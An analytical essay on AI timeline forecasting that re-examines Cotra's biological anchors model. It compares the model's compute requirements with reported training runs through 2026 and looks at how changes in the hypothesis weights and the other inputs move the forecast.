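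Under the self-indication assumption, a person's existence also favours hypotheses on which more observers exist. This raises the odds of easy evolution over hard evolution by a factor of about 10^1000, enough to overwhelm almost any biological evidence. But under the same assumption, anyone who gives any chance at all to there being infinitely many observers like them must become certain of it. Those who find this hard to accept need evidence from biology.

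Some of the best evidence comes from animals outside our line of descent, because we could exist without them. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago, yet octopuses developed good memories, visual communication and tool use. Crows and elephants, whose lines split from ours about 300 million and 100 million years ago, are also impressively intelligent. Without training, a crow called Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube.

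In slides on the same subject, Shulman gave three possible explanations. Human-level intelligence may evolve fairly easily from animals like these, the final step to humans may be very hard, or the common ancestor may by luck have had a nervous system that was unusually easy to build on. If the third explanation is right, a simulation that starts with a few dozen randomly connected neurons would have to find a similarly fortunate design by itself.

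The timing of evolution provides another clue. Shulman and Bostrom use a model in which intelligence requires a series of "hard steps", each of which would normally take longer than a planet stays habitable. Earth was habitable for roughly 4.4 billion years before humans appeared and may have another 1.1 billion left. Among planets where n hard steps all succeed, the share on which they finish as early as they did on Earth is about:

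**(4.4 ÷ 5.5)^n**

The share is 21% with seven steps and about 1% with twenty, so a history with hundreds of hard steps is very unlikely. The model also implies that there has been at most one hard step since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees, about six million years ago. But the model limits only the number of hard steps, and each could still have been extremely unlikely.

The researcher Ege Erdil estimated how much extra computation this luck might represent, using a model by Robin Hanson in which one expanding civilisation arises for every 10^20 planets. Erdil concluded that the adjustment was probably no more than a factor of a million.

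The adjustment is much smaller than 10^20 because one long run is more likely to complete all the steps than many short runs with the same total length. In the hard-steps model, the chance of completing n steps grows roughly as the nth power of the time available, so offsetting odds of one in 10^20 takes a run about 10^(20/n) times as long. The run would have to be about 2,000 times as long with six steps, Hanson's central estimate, and about five million times as long with three, the low end of his range.

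Erdil also argued that no adjustment may be needed. If everything important for general intelligence appeared in the last ten million years, and the last hard step came around 300 million years ago, the important part involved no unusual luck. But Cotra's total covers 600 million years, so a simulation that began with the first neurons would still have to repeat that step.

### How firm the inputs are

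Cotra's choice of a nematode as the typical animal may leave out most of the computation. Shulman and Bostrom counted insects instead. They cited an estimate that 10^19 insects are alive at any time and noted that most small ones may have only a few thousand neurons. If each insect has 3,000 neurons and each neuron performs 10^4 operations per second, the human average on Carlsmith's estimate, insects together perform 3 × 10^26 operations per second, thirty times Cotra's figure for nematodes. The insect figure is probably too high, because human neurons have an unusually large number of connections, but it would still be three times the nematode figure if insect neurons did a tenth as much.

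The level of detail the simulation needs is even less certain. Shulman and Bostrom allowed for 10^25 neurons across all animals and considered a wide range of ways to simulate them. At about one operation per neuron per second, simulating a billion years of evolution takes 3 × 10^41 FLOP, close to Cotra's estimate. Simple neuron models use about 1,000 operations per neuron per second, which raises the total to 3 × 10^44 FLOP, and the most detailed models raise it to more than 10^51. An upper limit can be based on whichever working simulation takes the least computation, but nobody knows which one that is.

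Erdil avoided counting animals by starting with the energy Earth receives, about 4 × 10^24 joules a year. The Landauer limit is the minimum energy physically needed to erase one bit of information. At that limit, and at a temperature close to that of outer space, Earth's energy would be enough for 10^47 erasures a year. Erdil then corrected for Earth's higher temperature, the inefficiency of physical systems, energy that had nothing to do with evolution, and the many erasures behind each operation. These corrections reduce the total over a billion years by about eleven orders of magnitude, to 10^45 FLOP. His ranges for the corrections would allow anything from 10^43 to 10^46 FLOP.

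Ahuja and Schmidt replaced the Landauer limit with the efficiency of the human body or brain and got upper limits of 2 × 10^40 and 6 × 10^40 FLOP, a little below Cotra's estimate. The assumption that people use energy more efficiently than the rest of nature isn't enough to produce these results. A brain that performs 10^15 operations per second on 20 watts would perform about 2 × 10^47 operations with a billion years of Earth's energy. To get 6 × 10^40, they must also have assumed that only about one part in three million of that energy went into computation. If the true share was larger, evolution did more computation, so their figures aren't firm limits.

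A natural process's energy budget also doesn't limit the energy needed to simulate it. As Ahuja and Schmidt acknowledge, the simulation can take more energy than the process itself.

### How much a deliberate search could save

Most of these objections would raise the estimate, but natural selection was also a very wasteful way to search for intelligence. Cotra's main examples were noisy selection and needlessly large populations. Shulman and Bostrom add that intelligence often has disadvantages, such as a greater need for food and slower growth, so selection can work against it. Animals that die early also have less time to benefit from learning. Much of natural selection was driven by contests unrelated to intelligence, such as the one between parasites and immune systems, and evolution keeps producing mutations that have always been fatal.

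Researchers could avoid much of this waste, but Shulman and Bostrom couldn't say whether doing so would save "5 or 10 or 25 orders of magnitude" of computation. Savings of ten orders of magnitude would more than offset the computation added by giving every nematode Minecraft hardware. Savings of five would leave the total with that hardware at 5 × 10^43 FLOP, still hundreds of times Cotra's estimate.

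Ahuja and Schmidt considered other ways to reduce the computation, such as simulating a smaller planet or skipping long periods when little changed. But a smaller planet would have fewer habitats and animals, so useful mutations would appear less often, and nobody knows which periods researchers could safely skip. Hobbhahn thought evolutionary algorithms were so much less efficient than other methods that he would reduce the evolution hypothesis's weight from 10% to 3%. That reduction makes sense for someone who expects training to need much less computation, but it doesn't show that 10^41 FLOP would be enough.

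### What is left of the limit

The need to simulate an environment, uncertain inputs and evolution's waste all affect the estimate of how much computation rerunning evolution would take, but they aren't reasons to doubt that it would work. Someone who accepts Erdil's estimate of 10^45 FLOP could raise the evolution hypothesis by four orders of magnitude and still put a total probability of 90% on 2020 methods being enough. Cotra's distribution for that hypothesis is already wide enough to cover many of these corrections, but not the computation needed to simulate every molecule.

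The search-space objection is a reason to lower the 90% itself, since more computation doesn't help if the designs researchers search include nothing transformative. Observer selection would also be a reason to lower it if intelligence was extraordinarily unlikely to evolve on Earth, but the intelligence of octopuses and crows counts against much of that worry. If luck reduced the computation evolution needed by only a factor of a million, that would only increase the computation needed to rerun evolution.

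Doubts about whether evolution's computation is an upper limit affect only part of Cotra's 90% total. She gives 80% to the long-horizon hypothesis and those requiring less computation, and that figure doesn't depend on evolution. In the remaining 20% of cases, her weights imply a 50% chance that the evolution hypothesis is right. Lowering that chance to 25%, because researchers might not know what to search, would reduce the total to 85%.

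A sceptic who puts one third on the long-horizon hypothesis and those below it depends much more on evolution. This person's total is 67% with even odds in the remaining cases, and 50% with a one-in-four chance. If evolution isn't a reliable limit, the total therefore falls most for people who give these hypotheses little weight.

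## How training runs since 2020 compare with the estimates

OpenAI used about 3 × 10^23 FLOP to train GPT-3 in 2020. The largest reported run of 2026 used nearly 10^27, roughly 3,000 times as much. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% range of fourfold to sixfold. Cotra's lowest median was 10^28 FLOP, so the largest runs are getting close to it even before accounting for better algorithms.

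### The largest runs

Developers often don't publish how much computation they used to train a model. When Epoch AI can find the details, it calculates the amount from the model's size and training data, or from the number of chips and how long they ran. Otherwise it estimates the amount from benchmark scores. It tested the benchmark method on models whose training computation it already knew, and the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% range of 1.1 to 5.

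Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took under 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier. That figure includes reinforcement learning as well as the initial training on text, according to backslashN (2026) in the forum thread *backslashN's Shortform*. Vladimir Nesov replied there that "most" leaves room for bigger runs, and guessed 3 × 10^26 FLOP for Claude Fable 5.0. For OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero*, cites a New York Times figure of nearly 10^27 FLOP.

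| Year | Model | Training computation (FLOP) | How firm the figure is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | GPT-3 | 3 × 10^23 | Firm |
| 2023 | GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10^25 | Epoch AI: low precision, from chips and training time |
| 2023 | Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 5.0 × 10^25 | Epoch AI: low precision, partly from benchmark scores |
| 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | Epoch AI: high precision, from size and data |
| 2025 | GPT-4.5 | 6.4 × 10^25 | Epoch AI: low precision |
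| 2025 | Grok 3 | 4.6 × 10^26 | Epoch AI: high precision |
| 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | 1.5 × 10^26 | Epoch AI: speculative, probably 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26 |
| 2025 | Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 | Epoch AI: approximate |
| 2026 | Most Claude models | Under 10^26 | Stated by the developer |
| 2026 | Claude Fable 5.0 | 3 × 10^26 | Nesov's guess |
| 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Nearly 10^27 | Newspaper figure, reported second-hand |

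Some of these estimates could easily be off by a factor of three or four. Kaplan wrote that public estimates for Claude models have typically been too high, and Nesov lowered his guess of 3 × 10^26 FLOP for the Claude Opus 4 series because of Anthropic's statement. The GPT-4.5 figure may be too low. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) puts the cost of initial training at around $200 million for GPT-4.5, and the cost of training Grok 4 at around $500 million. At Grok 4's price per operation, $200 million buys 2 × 10^26 FLOP. But errors of this size hardly matter here, because Cotra's medians span 13 orders of magnitude.

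The raw amounts of training compute are close to what Cotra projected. She expected a $1 billion run of 4 × 10^26 FLOP in 2025, and her growth rates give about 7 × 10^26 for 2026. Grok 4 used slightly more compute than the 2025 figure, at about half the cost, and GPT-6 Astra used slightly more than the 2026 figure.

### Distance from the medians

Without any conversion, a run of 10^27 FLOP is a tenth of the lifetime median, 10,000 times smaller than the short-horizon median, about 30 million times smaller than the medium-horizon median, and 10^14 times smaller than the evolution median. A Claude model that used 10^26 FLOP falls short of each median by another factor of ten.

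This comparison understates how far developers have come, because the medians are for the methods of 2020. The standard correction multiplies a run by the efficiency that researchers have gained since then:

**2020-equivalent compute = actual computation × (efficiency gain per year)^(years since 2020)**

How a 2026 training run of 10^26 FLOP compares with the estimates depends on how fast algorithms have improved since 2020. At Cotra's short-horizon rate, the requirement halves every three years, so six years of progress give a factor of four and the run is equivalent to 4 × 10^26 FLOP with 2020 algorithms. If algorithms improved threefold a year, the factor is 3^6, or 729, and the run is equivalent to 7 × 10^28 FLOP. At the sixfold yearly rate that Ho and colleagues estimated, the factor is about 47,000 and the run is equivalent to 5 × 10^30 FLOP. The run is therefore well below the lifetime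 median at the slowest of these rates and just under the short-horizon median of 10^31 at the fastest.

| Run | Actual FLOP | At Cotra's short-horizon rate | At threefold a year | At sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 4 × 10^25 | 6 × 10^26 | 5 × 10^27 |
| Grok 4, 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | 2 × 10^27 | 1 × 10^29 | 4 × 10^30 |
| Claude model at 10^26, 2026 | 10^26 | 4 × 10^26 | 7 × 10^28 | 5 × 10^30 |
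| GPT-6 Astra, 2026 | 10^27 | 4 × 10^27 | 7 × 10^29 | 5 × 10^31 |

At threefold a year, GPT-6 Astra exceeds both the lifetime median and the median for the GPT-N anchor that Cotra added in 2022, which is 3 × 10^29 FLOP. At sixfold a year, it also exceeds the short-horizon median. At the fastest rate, it still falls short of the medium-horizon median by a factor of about 600 and of the evolution median by a factor of two billion.

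*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* cites a figure that supports the middle column. In a 2025 review, John Crox used Epoch AI's data to estimate that effective compute, which combines computation and efficiency, grew 10.7-fold a year. Six years of that growth from GPT-3 comes to about 4 × 10^29 FLOP.

### Which rate to believe

Anthropic's disclosure is evidence for a fast rate, because some of its models advanced the frontier in 2026 with less than a quarter of the computation that xAI had used for Grok 3 a year or so earlier. But part of that gap may reflect how xAI trained its models. The news site Transformer reported in *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that Grok 4 wasn't markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5, and that some people suspected it lacked other developers' algorithmic improvements.

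Progress may also have sped up recently, in which case a six-year average would understate the current pace. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, examined how well 13 OpenAI models predicted a fixed set of material from the company's own codebase. The error, measured as log-perplexity, fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. Better methods and more computation both lower this error, so the acceleration isn't a direct measure of efficiency gains.

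Other evidence suggests that the threefold and sixfold rates are too high for this purpose. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small language models with the published recipes and public datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. At a budget of 10^19 FLOP, better data made training 12 times more efficient and better models 3.7 times. If the two gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold in six years, or a little under twofold a year. The runs were tiny and the test questions fairly easy, and efficiency gains can be larger in bigger runs and on harder tasks.

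Cotra's requirement already assumes that researchers have the data they need, so at least some of the gain from better data shouldn't count as progress beyond 2020 methods. Removing the data gain entirely from Patel and Han's result leaves a factor of 3.7, almost the same as the factor of four at Cotra's short-horizon rate. That agreement is probably luck, but the comparison depends heavily on what the 2020 requirement includes.

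Her allowance for two to five years of design work has a similar effect. If it covers everything researchers invented by 2022, only four years of progress remain, and a 10^26 FLOP run counts as 8 × 10^27 FLOP at threefold progress a year or 10^29 at sixfold. If it covers inventions up to 2025, one year remains, and the same run counts as only 3 × 10^26 or 6 × 10^26 FLOP. With the five-year allowance, even GPT-6 Astra stays below the lifetime median at both rates.

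Reasoning models complicate the conversion further, because the extra computation they use when answering offsets part of the saving in training. Epoch AI estimated that the new training techniques behind them let developers cut the initial training about tenfold for the same performance. Removing that factor of ten would lower the sixfold result for a 10^26 run from 5 × 10^30 to 5 × 10^29 FLOP. In *More compute, more capability*, the UK AI Security Institute found that the measured ability of AI agents changes with how much computation testers let them use, so a capability score depends on the test's computation limit as well as the training run.

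It is also unclear what to count as training. A developer can use a large model to write training data for a smaller one, and Epoch AI asks whether the smaller model's total should then include the computation used to train the larger one. Nesov suspects that Anthropic may have made one of its Opus models partly this way. If so, 10^26 FLOP could be accurate for the final run but leave out much of the computation needed to produce the model.

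### What passing a median would mean

The short-horizon hypothesis gives a very wide distribution with a median of 10^31 FLOP in 2020 terms. If the hypothesis is right, a training run equivalent to that amount has an even chance of being enough, and one failure at that scale would rule out only the lower half of the distribution.

The hypotheses are also about transformative AI, and a model can be extremely useful and still fall far short of that. *My picture of the present in AI* (2026) estimates that AI made engineering work at AI companies 1.6 times faster but overall AI progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times faster. METR later found that capabilities at Anthropic improved about twice as fast as in the year before, which is a larger speedup but still far from making the economy grow ten times faster.

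Such a model could take time to affect the economy after it is trained, so slow growth alone doesn't prove that nobody has trained one. But these estimates concern work inside AI companies, where adoption is fast. If a 2026 model could do nearly everything a remote worker does, its effects there should already be much larger.

### Repeating the low-end cut

Since nobody had built transformative AI by 2020, Cotra ruled out compute requirements below what the largest training run had used, and discounted requirements between that and roughly what $30 billion would buy. The same rule gives a higher cutoff in 2026, because the largest run is now about 10^27 FLOP. At Grok 4's price per FLOP, $30 billion buys 3 × 10^28 FLOP. Multiplying both numbers by the efficiency gained since 2020 gives the range over which the new discount should fade out.

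The effect on the weights depends on the shape of each distribution. Suppose each is a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with a standard deviation of four orders of magnitude, or five for evolution. With the lifetime median at its original 10^27 FLOP, Cotra's 2020 cut would remove 32% of the lifetime distribution and 7% of the short-horizon one, reasonably close to the 30% and 10% she reported. The table uses the 2026 cut instead. It multiplies each weight by the share that survives the 2026 cut divided by the share that survived the 2020 cut, then rescales the results to add up to 100%, apart from rounding.

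| Hypothesis | Cotra's weight | Efficiency up fourfold since 2020 | Up threefold a year | Up sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 5% | 3% | 2% | 1% |
| Short horizon | 20% | 18% | 14% | 11% |
| Genome | 10% | 10% | 10% | 9% |
| Medium horizon | 30% | 31% | 31% | 31% |
| Long horizon | 15% | 16% | 18% | 20% |
| Evolution | 10% | 11% | 12% | 14% |
| Residual | 10% | 11% | 12% | 14% |

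In every column, the cut shifts weight towards hypotheses that require more compute. The combined weight of the lifetime and short-horizon hypotheses falls from 25% to between 12% and 21%. The cut also removes the lowest part of each distribution, so the combined estimate of the requirement rises by more than it would from the change in weights alone.

Faster algorithmic progress makes every run equivalent to more compute with 2020 methods, and so rules out more of the low requirements. On this rule alone, six years of rapid improvement would, oddly, make transformative AI look harder to build than it did in 2020.

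### What the cut leaves out

The cut uses only the fact that nobody has built transformative AI yet, and does not account for how close existing models have come. We should expect models to already do a great deal of valuable work if the true requirement is ten times the current frontier, but their abilities would be more surprising if it is a hundred million times the frontier.

By 2026 the best models could do long and difficult tasks. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites METR's finding that Claude Mythos Preview could work for at least 16 hours, near the limit of what METR's tasks can measure. It also reports that AI systems solved about 20% of a test of reproducing research results in 2024 and nearly all of it fifteen months later. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported that Claude Fable 5.2 set a record on Epoch AI's index of overall capability, scoring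 higher than the earlier trend for reasoning models predicted.

Multiplying odds combines the two kinds of evidence. At threefold progress a year, the cut changes the odds of the short horizon against the long horizon from 20:15 to about 12:15. The abilities of 2026 models would restore the original odds if they were only about 1.7 times as likely under the short-horizon hypothesis as under the long-horizon one. At sixfold progress a year, they would have to be about 2.3 times as likely.

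Nobody can calculate that ratio, because Cotra's model doesn't predict what a system should be able to do before it is transformative. There is still a good argument that it exceeds two. Cotra expected short-horizon training to be enough for jobs like finding citations, booking appointments and writing routine code. Models can now do much more than that, even though developers still train them mostly with very short horizons.

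The last point follows from how Cotra averaged horizons. Until about September 2024, according to Epoch AI, most language models used 100 times as much computation to learn from text as they did in later training. Learning from text gives feedback after about one second of experience. If the later training takes a share q of the computation and adds few pieces of feedback, the average is:

**Effective horizon ≈ 1 second ÷ (1 − q)**

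When later training takes 1% of the computation (q = 1%), the effective horizon is barely over a second, however long its tasks are. Developers have since greatly expanded later training, but the horizon is only about two seconds if later training takes half the computation and ten seconds if it takes 90%. All three horizons are near the bottom of Cotra's short-horizon band.

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander comes to the opposite conclusion. He considers the "seconds" anchor ruled out because AI systems can already do most tasks that take people seconds, and nobody has AGI. But the horizon is the wait for feedback in training, and he treats it as the length of a task a model can do. A model that trains on feedback that takes seconds to arrive and then completes 16-hour tasks is evidence for the short-horizon hypothesis. The failure of existing runs to produce transformative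 AI counts against that hypothesis, but by no more than the cut.

### Which hypotheses gained and which lost

The short-horizon hypothesis has probably become more plausible relative to the long-horizon one since 2020. Cotra expected a long horizon mainly because she thought a model would need to learn unfamiliar skills as efficiently as a person. Training runs since then haven't directly tested that need, but models can now do long tasks without this ability, so the long horizon is less clearly the default than it was. It would become more plausible again if models kept improving on tasks close to their training but remained poor at learning new jobs.

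The model size assumed in all three neural-network hypotheses may also have been too high. Nesov guesses that the Opus 4 models use about 450 billion parameters for each word or word fragment. At two operations per parameter and three or four fragments per subjective second, such a model would perform about 3 × 10^12 operations per subjective second. That is about 1/300 of Cotra's central figure for the brain and 1/3,000 of the figure she used for a transformative model. Better algorithms explain some of the difference, and a transformative model might have to be much larger than the Opus 4 models. But if it could be even ten times smaller than Cotra assumed, her formula would give a training requirement about 60 times lower.

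The lifetime hypothesis now looks less likely under most conversions, because developers have passed its median without getting transformative AI. The median is still above the largest training runs only under the longest design allowance or a slow rate of progress. The most natural reading of the hypothesis was a large model that learns as efficiently as a baby, and no developer has trained one. Cotra also considered a much smaller model with a short horizon, running on 10^11 or 10^12 operations per subjective second. Nesov guesses that the Opus models are only slightly above that range, and they are far more capable than she had reason to expect. They still weren't transformative at around 10^26 FLOP, which is more than she had calculated for that kind of run.

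The cut leaves the medium horizon's share almost unchanged, and the abilities of existing models favour shorter horizons but do not rule it out. Future runs will look more like the ones the medium horizon describes if developers devote most of their computation to tasks that last hours or days and each give only one useful signal. The runs in the table provide almost no evidence about the genome hypothesis, since none of them used a compact network in which each parameter does millions of operations.

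Ruling out small requirements leaves more probability for everything larger, so the evolution anchor and the residual gain a few points. No run has come anywhere near the scale at which they differ from the rest, so the gain doesn't reflect any new evidence about a 10^41 FLOP run.

The residual might be right for two reasons, and progress since 2020 is evidence mainly about one of them. That reason is that gradient descent could get stuck far below transformative ability, in which case progress might well have stalled somewhere in the 3,000-fold increase since GPT-3. Suppose someone thinks the progress up to 2026 was half as likely if the methods were going to fail. If the whole residual represented such failures, that person would lower it from the 12% in the table's threefold column to about 6%. The other reason is that Cotra's estimates of size or data could be far too low while the methods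 keep working. Progress would then have continued anyway, so it is much weaker evidence against that part of the residual. Cotra never divided the 10% between the two reasons, so the record isn't enough to calculate a new figure for the whole residual.

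## How much the weights moved the forecast

Besides her best guess, Cotra gave a conservative and an aggressive version of the forecast, each as far from it as she found plausible.

| | Conservative | Best guess | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformative AI by 2036 | 2% | 18% | 45% |
| Transformative AI by 2100 | 60% | 80% | 90% |
| Median year | 2090 | 2050 | 2040 |

The odds for 2036 are about forty times as high in the aggressive version as in the conservative one, while the odds for 2100 are only six times as high. So the near-term figures, which mattered most to Open Philanthropy, changed the most between versions.

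The two versions differ in their inputs as well as their weights. For instance, Cotra's conservative figure for the largest training run of 2025 was $300 million instead of $1 billion. At her rates of growth, the lower figure delays the forecast by little more than a year, so most of the forty-year delay must come from other inputs.

The range is also lopsided, with a median ten years earlier at one end and forty years later at the other, because of how the model converts computation into time.

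### What an error costs in years

If the compute requirement is too high or too low, the resulting error in the date depends on how fast 2020-equivalent compute is growing:

**Years of error = orders of magnitude of error ÷ log₁₀(growth per year)**

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander says that Cotra and Tom Davidson (who extended her model in 2023) expected growth of 3.6-fold a year. The measured figure, from John Crox's review of Davidson's model, is 10.7-fold. The table shows how far an error of three orders of magnitude shifts the forecast at these rates and at two rates taken from Cotra's trends.

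| Growth per year | Where the rate comes from | Cost of a thousandfold error |
|---|---|---|
| 1.36-fold | Cotra's trends once spending reaches 1% of GDP and algorithms stop improving | 22 years |
| 2.6-fold | Cotra's trends from 2025 to the early 2040s | 7 years |
| 3.6-fold | Alexander's figure for Cotra and Davidson | 5 years |
| 10.7-fold | Crox's review, using Epoch AI's data | 3 years |

If developers can't afford the required training compute by the early 2040s, they have to wait for the slow growth in the first row to make it affordable. So pessimistic assumptions delay Cotra's median much more than optimistic ones advance it.

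The weights affect the date less when growth is faster. The lifetime and evolution medians are 13 orders of magnitude apart, a gap that takes 23 years to cross at 3.6-fold annual growth and under 13 years at 10.7-fold. But if the residual stays at 10%, the forecast can't rise above 90% at any rate of growth. Faster growth only brings forward the year when the residual accounts for nearly all the remaining doubt.

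### Whether the middle anchor is enough

Alexander observes that the highest and lowest anchors cancel out, so keeping only the medium-horizon hypothesis barely changes the model's estimates. Cotra's numbers support this for the median. With her weights, the geometric mean of the six median requirements is about 3.5 × 10^34 FLOP, close to the medium-horizon median of 3 × 10^34 FLOP.

The dates also roughly agree. The next table shows when developers could afford the median requirement of each hypothesis if that hypothesis were certain. It uses Cotra's trends but assumes that hardware and algorithms improve at full speed until they reach their limits. Her curves flatten gradually, so her dates would be somewhat later.

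| If this hypothesis were certain | Median requirement affordable |
|---|---|
| Lifetime | About 2028 |
| Short horizon | Mid-2030s |
| Genome | Early 2040s |
| Medium horizon | Mid-2040s |
| Long horizon | 2060s |
| Evolution | After 2100 |

Cotra's full mixture has a median of 2052, or a little before 2050 without the residual. The medium horizon alone gives a median within a few years of that.

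Alexander's explanation is less convincing. He writes that the differences between the horizons matter little when the model has to cover twelve orders of magnitude. But the short and long horizons are seven orders of magnitude apart, and their dates in the table are almost thirty years apart. The differences cancel because Cotra put 35% of the weight on hypotheses below the medium horizon and 25% on those above it. Someone who put most of the weight on one side would get a very different median.

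### Hobbhahn's version

Hobbhahn reworked the model in 2022 and produced a best guess, an aggressive version and what he called his independent impression (labelled "personal view" in the table).

| | Cotra, 2020 | Hobbhahn, best guess | Hobbhahn, personal view | Hobbhahn, aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 5% | 10% | 10% | 16% |
| Short horizon | 20% | 24% | 30% | 40% |
| Genome | 10% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
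| Medium horizon | 30% | 35% | 31% | 20% |
| Long horizon | 15% | 17% | 13% | 10% |
| Evolution | 10% | 3% | 5% | 3% |
| Left over | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Better algorithms halve the requirement every | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.3 to 1.6 years | 1.3 to 1.6 years | 1 to 1.3 years |
| Price of computation halves every | 2.5 years | 2.8 years | 3 years | 2.5 years |
| Model's operations per second, relative to a brain | 10 times | About a third | About two thirds | A tenth |
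| 10% chance by | 2032 | 2025 | 2028 | Before 2025 |
| Median | 2052 | 2036 | 2041 | 2032 |
| 75% chance by | 2085 | 2052 | 2058 | 2038 |

Hobbhahn only moved weight between the six hypotheses, and the total is 90% in every column. So none of these medians comes from greater confidence that at least one of them is right.

His best guess is 16 years earlier than Cotra's, and his new weights account for a small part of the difference. With Cotra's median requirements, they lower the average requirement by a factor of about seven. Shrinking the model lowers the requirement for each neural-network hypothesis about 500-fold, because his model runs on about a thirtieth as many operations per second as Cotra's, and in her training formula that also means fewer parameters and less feedback. Faster algorithmic progress lowers the medium-horizon requirement by a further factor of 4 to 20 by 2036, unless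 it reaches a limit first.

The weights have a larger effect in the aggressive version. Over half the probability goes to the lifetime and short-horizon hypotheses, which lowers the average requirement about 150-fold. The smaller model still matters more, lowering the requirement for the neural-network hypotheses about 4,000-fold.

Hobbhahn told readers to look only at the final distribution and not to take the exact weights in his personal view seriously. He had adjusted the weights to allow for things the model leaves out, including wars, pandemics and economic disruption. His 13% weight on the long horizon therefore reflects more than his judgment about horizons. Cotra may have done something similar, if Shah remembered correctly that she put more weight on the long horizon and evolution because she expected problems in general.

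By December 2023 Hobbhahn thought that even his aggressive version gave dates that were too late, and his median was 2030 or earlier.

### Forty years from the other inputs

A forecasting tournament provided the clearest test of everything in the model except the weights. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it from June to October 2022 with 169 people, 80 of them superforecasters, and some questions corresponded to inputs in Cotra's model. Rose Hadshar and the institute put the superforecasters' answers on hardware prices, spending and algorithms into Cotra's spreadsheet without changing the compute requirement or its weights. The model then gave a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2070 and 60% by 2100, and its median moved from about 2050 to about 2090.

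Much of the delay came from slower expected growth in spending. The superforecasters expected spending on a training run to rise from $35 million in 2024 to $100 million in 2030. At that pace, a run in 2040 would cost about $600 million, while Cotra's two-year doubling gives about $180 billion. Spending alone therefore accounts for a difference of two and a half orders of magnitude, before any difference in hardware or algorithms.

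These inputs turned out to be unreliable. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-4 cost about $50 million to train in 2022, already more than the superforecasters expected for 2024. On hardware, one participant pointed out that five of the eight team members who gave forecasts had relied on faulty data, and that many forecasters had used an outdated Wikipedia article. The exercise is therefore weak evidence about when transformative AI will arrive, but it does show that someone can accept all of Cotra's weights and still reach a forecast forty years away from hers.

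Hadshar later chose a mixture of the two sets of inputs. It included a $650 million training run in 2025, spending that doubles every three years, and somewhat faster algorithmic progress than Cotra assumed. With Cotra's compute requirement unchanged, these inputs gave a probability of about 53% by 2050, slightly above Cotra's 46%, because slower spending growth and faster algorithmic progress largely offset each other.

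### Changing only the requirement

In a comment on *Draft report on AI timelines*, Kokotajlo called Cotra's report the best thing anyone had written on the subject, but thought the distribution of the 2020 requirement should be substantially lower. In a later discussion of the tournament, he said that replacing only this distribution with one he found reasonable, and keeping all her other inputs, gave a median of around 2030. A more pessimistic distribution could push the date as far into the future as anyone liked.

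On Cotra's trends, a median of 2030 implies a 2020 requirement of about 10^29 FLOP, more than five orders of magnitude below her weighted average. A forecaster who changed only Cotra's weights would have to put most of the probability on the lifetime hypothesis to reach 2030, because even complete certainty in the short-horizon hypothesis gives a date in the mid-2030s. The forecaster could instead change Cotra's medians, for example by assuming a smaller model, as Hobbhahn did.

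The model's size is therefore at least as important as the weights, and Cotra's evidence for it was thin. *Open Thread 422*, a 2026 post on Alexander's blog, relays an objection from a reader, David Schneider-Joseph. He argues that most of Cotra's comparisons of technology with nature, such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves, had little to do with the machine-learning algorithms of 2020 and would have given much the same answer 20 years earlier or later.

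If so, it isn't clear which year's algorithms the requirement describes. At a two-year halving time, 20 years of progress changes the requirement about a thousandfold. An error that size would match the one in the first table and affect all three neural-network hypotheses, whatever their weights.

### Growth that feeds on itself

Davidson's 2023 model kept Cotra's basic structure, including the option of putting some probability on no amount of computation being enough, but it modeled growth differently. According to Open Philanthropy's summary of his report, he estimated that AI able to do all cognitive tasks would need 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI able to do 20% of them.

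In his model, AI speeds up research on algorithms and hardware before it can do every cognitive task in the economy. He expected AI that can do 20% of those tasks to make AI research 1.3 to 1.8 times faster. The speedup grows as AI takes over more tasks, and cuts the time from 20% to 100% by a factor of about 2.5. Rising investment also shortens that time.

According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, this moved the median from 2053 to 2043. The date came out earlier because growth accelerated, even though Davidson's central requirement, 10^36 FLOP with 2020 algorithms, was about thirty times Cotra's medium-horizon median.

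Alexander writes that when Crox put Epoch AI's measurements into Davidson's model, the date for AGI moved to 2030. He takes this as evidence that one badly estimated input, algorithmic progress, accounts for most of Cotra's error. In his February 2025 write-up, Crox reports making two changes and gives the effect of each.

| Version of Davidson's model | Full automation of the economy |
|---|---|
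| Original settings | About 2040 |
| Measured growth only | Late 2034 |
| Lower requirement only | 2032 |
| Both changes | Late 2028, or 2030 as an average over scenarios |

The measured growth rates alone brought the date forward by about five years, and the lower requirement alone by eight. Crox had cut the requirement by almost four orders of magnitude, from 10^36 to 2 × 10^32 FLOP with 2022 algorithms. The better growth figures therefore explain only part of the shift to 2030.

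The new requirement rests on a guess that the AI systems of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks. Crox extrapolated from there using Davidson's model, which puts roughly six orders of magnitude between 1% and 100% automation. He admitted that the 2.5% was hard to support with evidence. But if each tenfold increase in automation takes three orders of magnitude, starting from 10% instead of 1% changes the date by only about three years at 10.7-fold growth a year.

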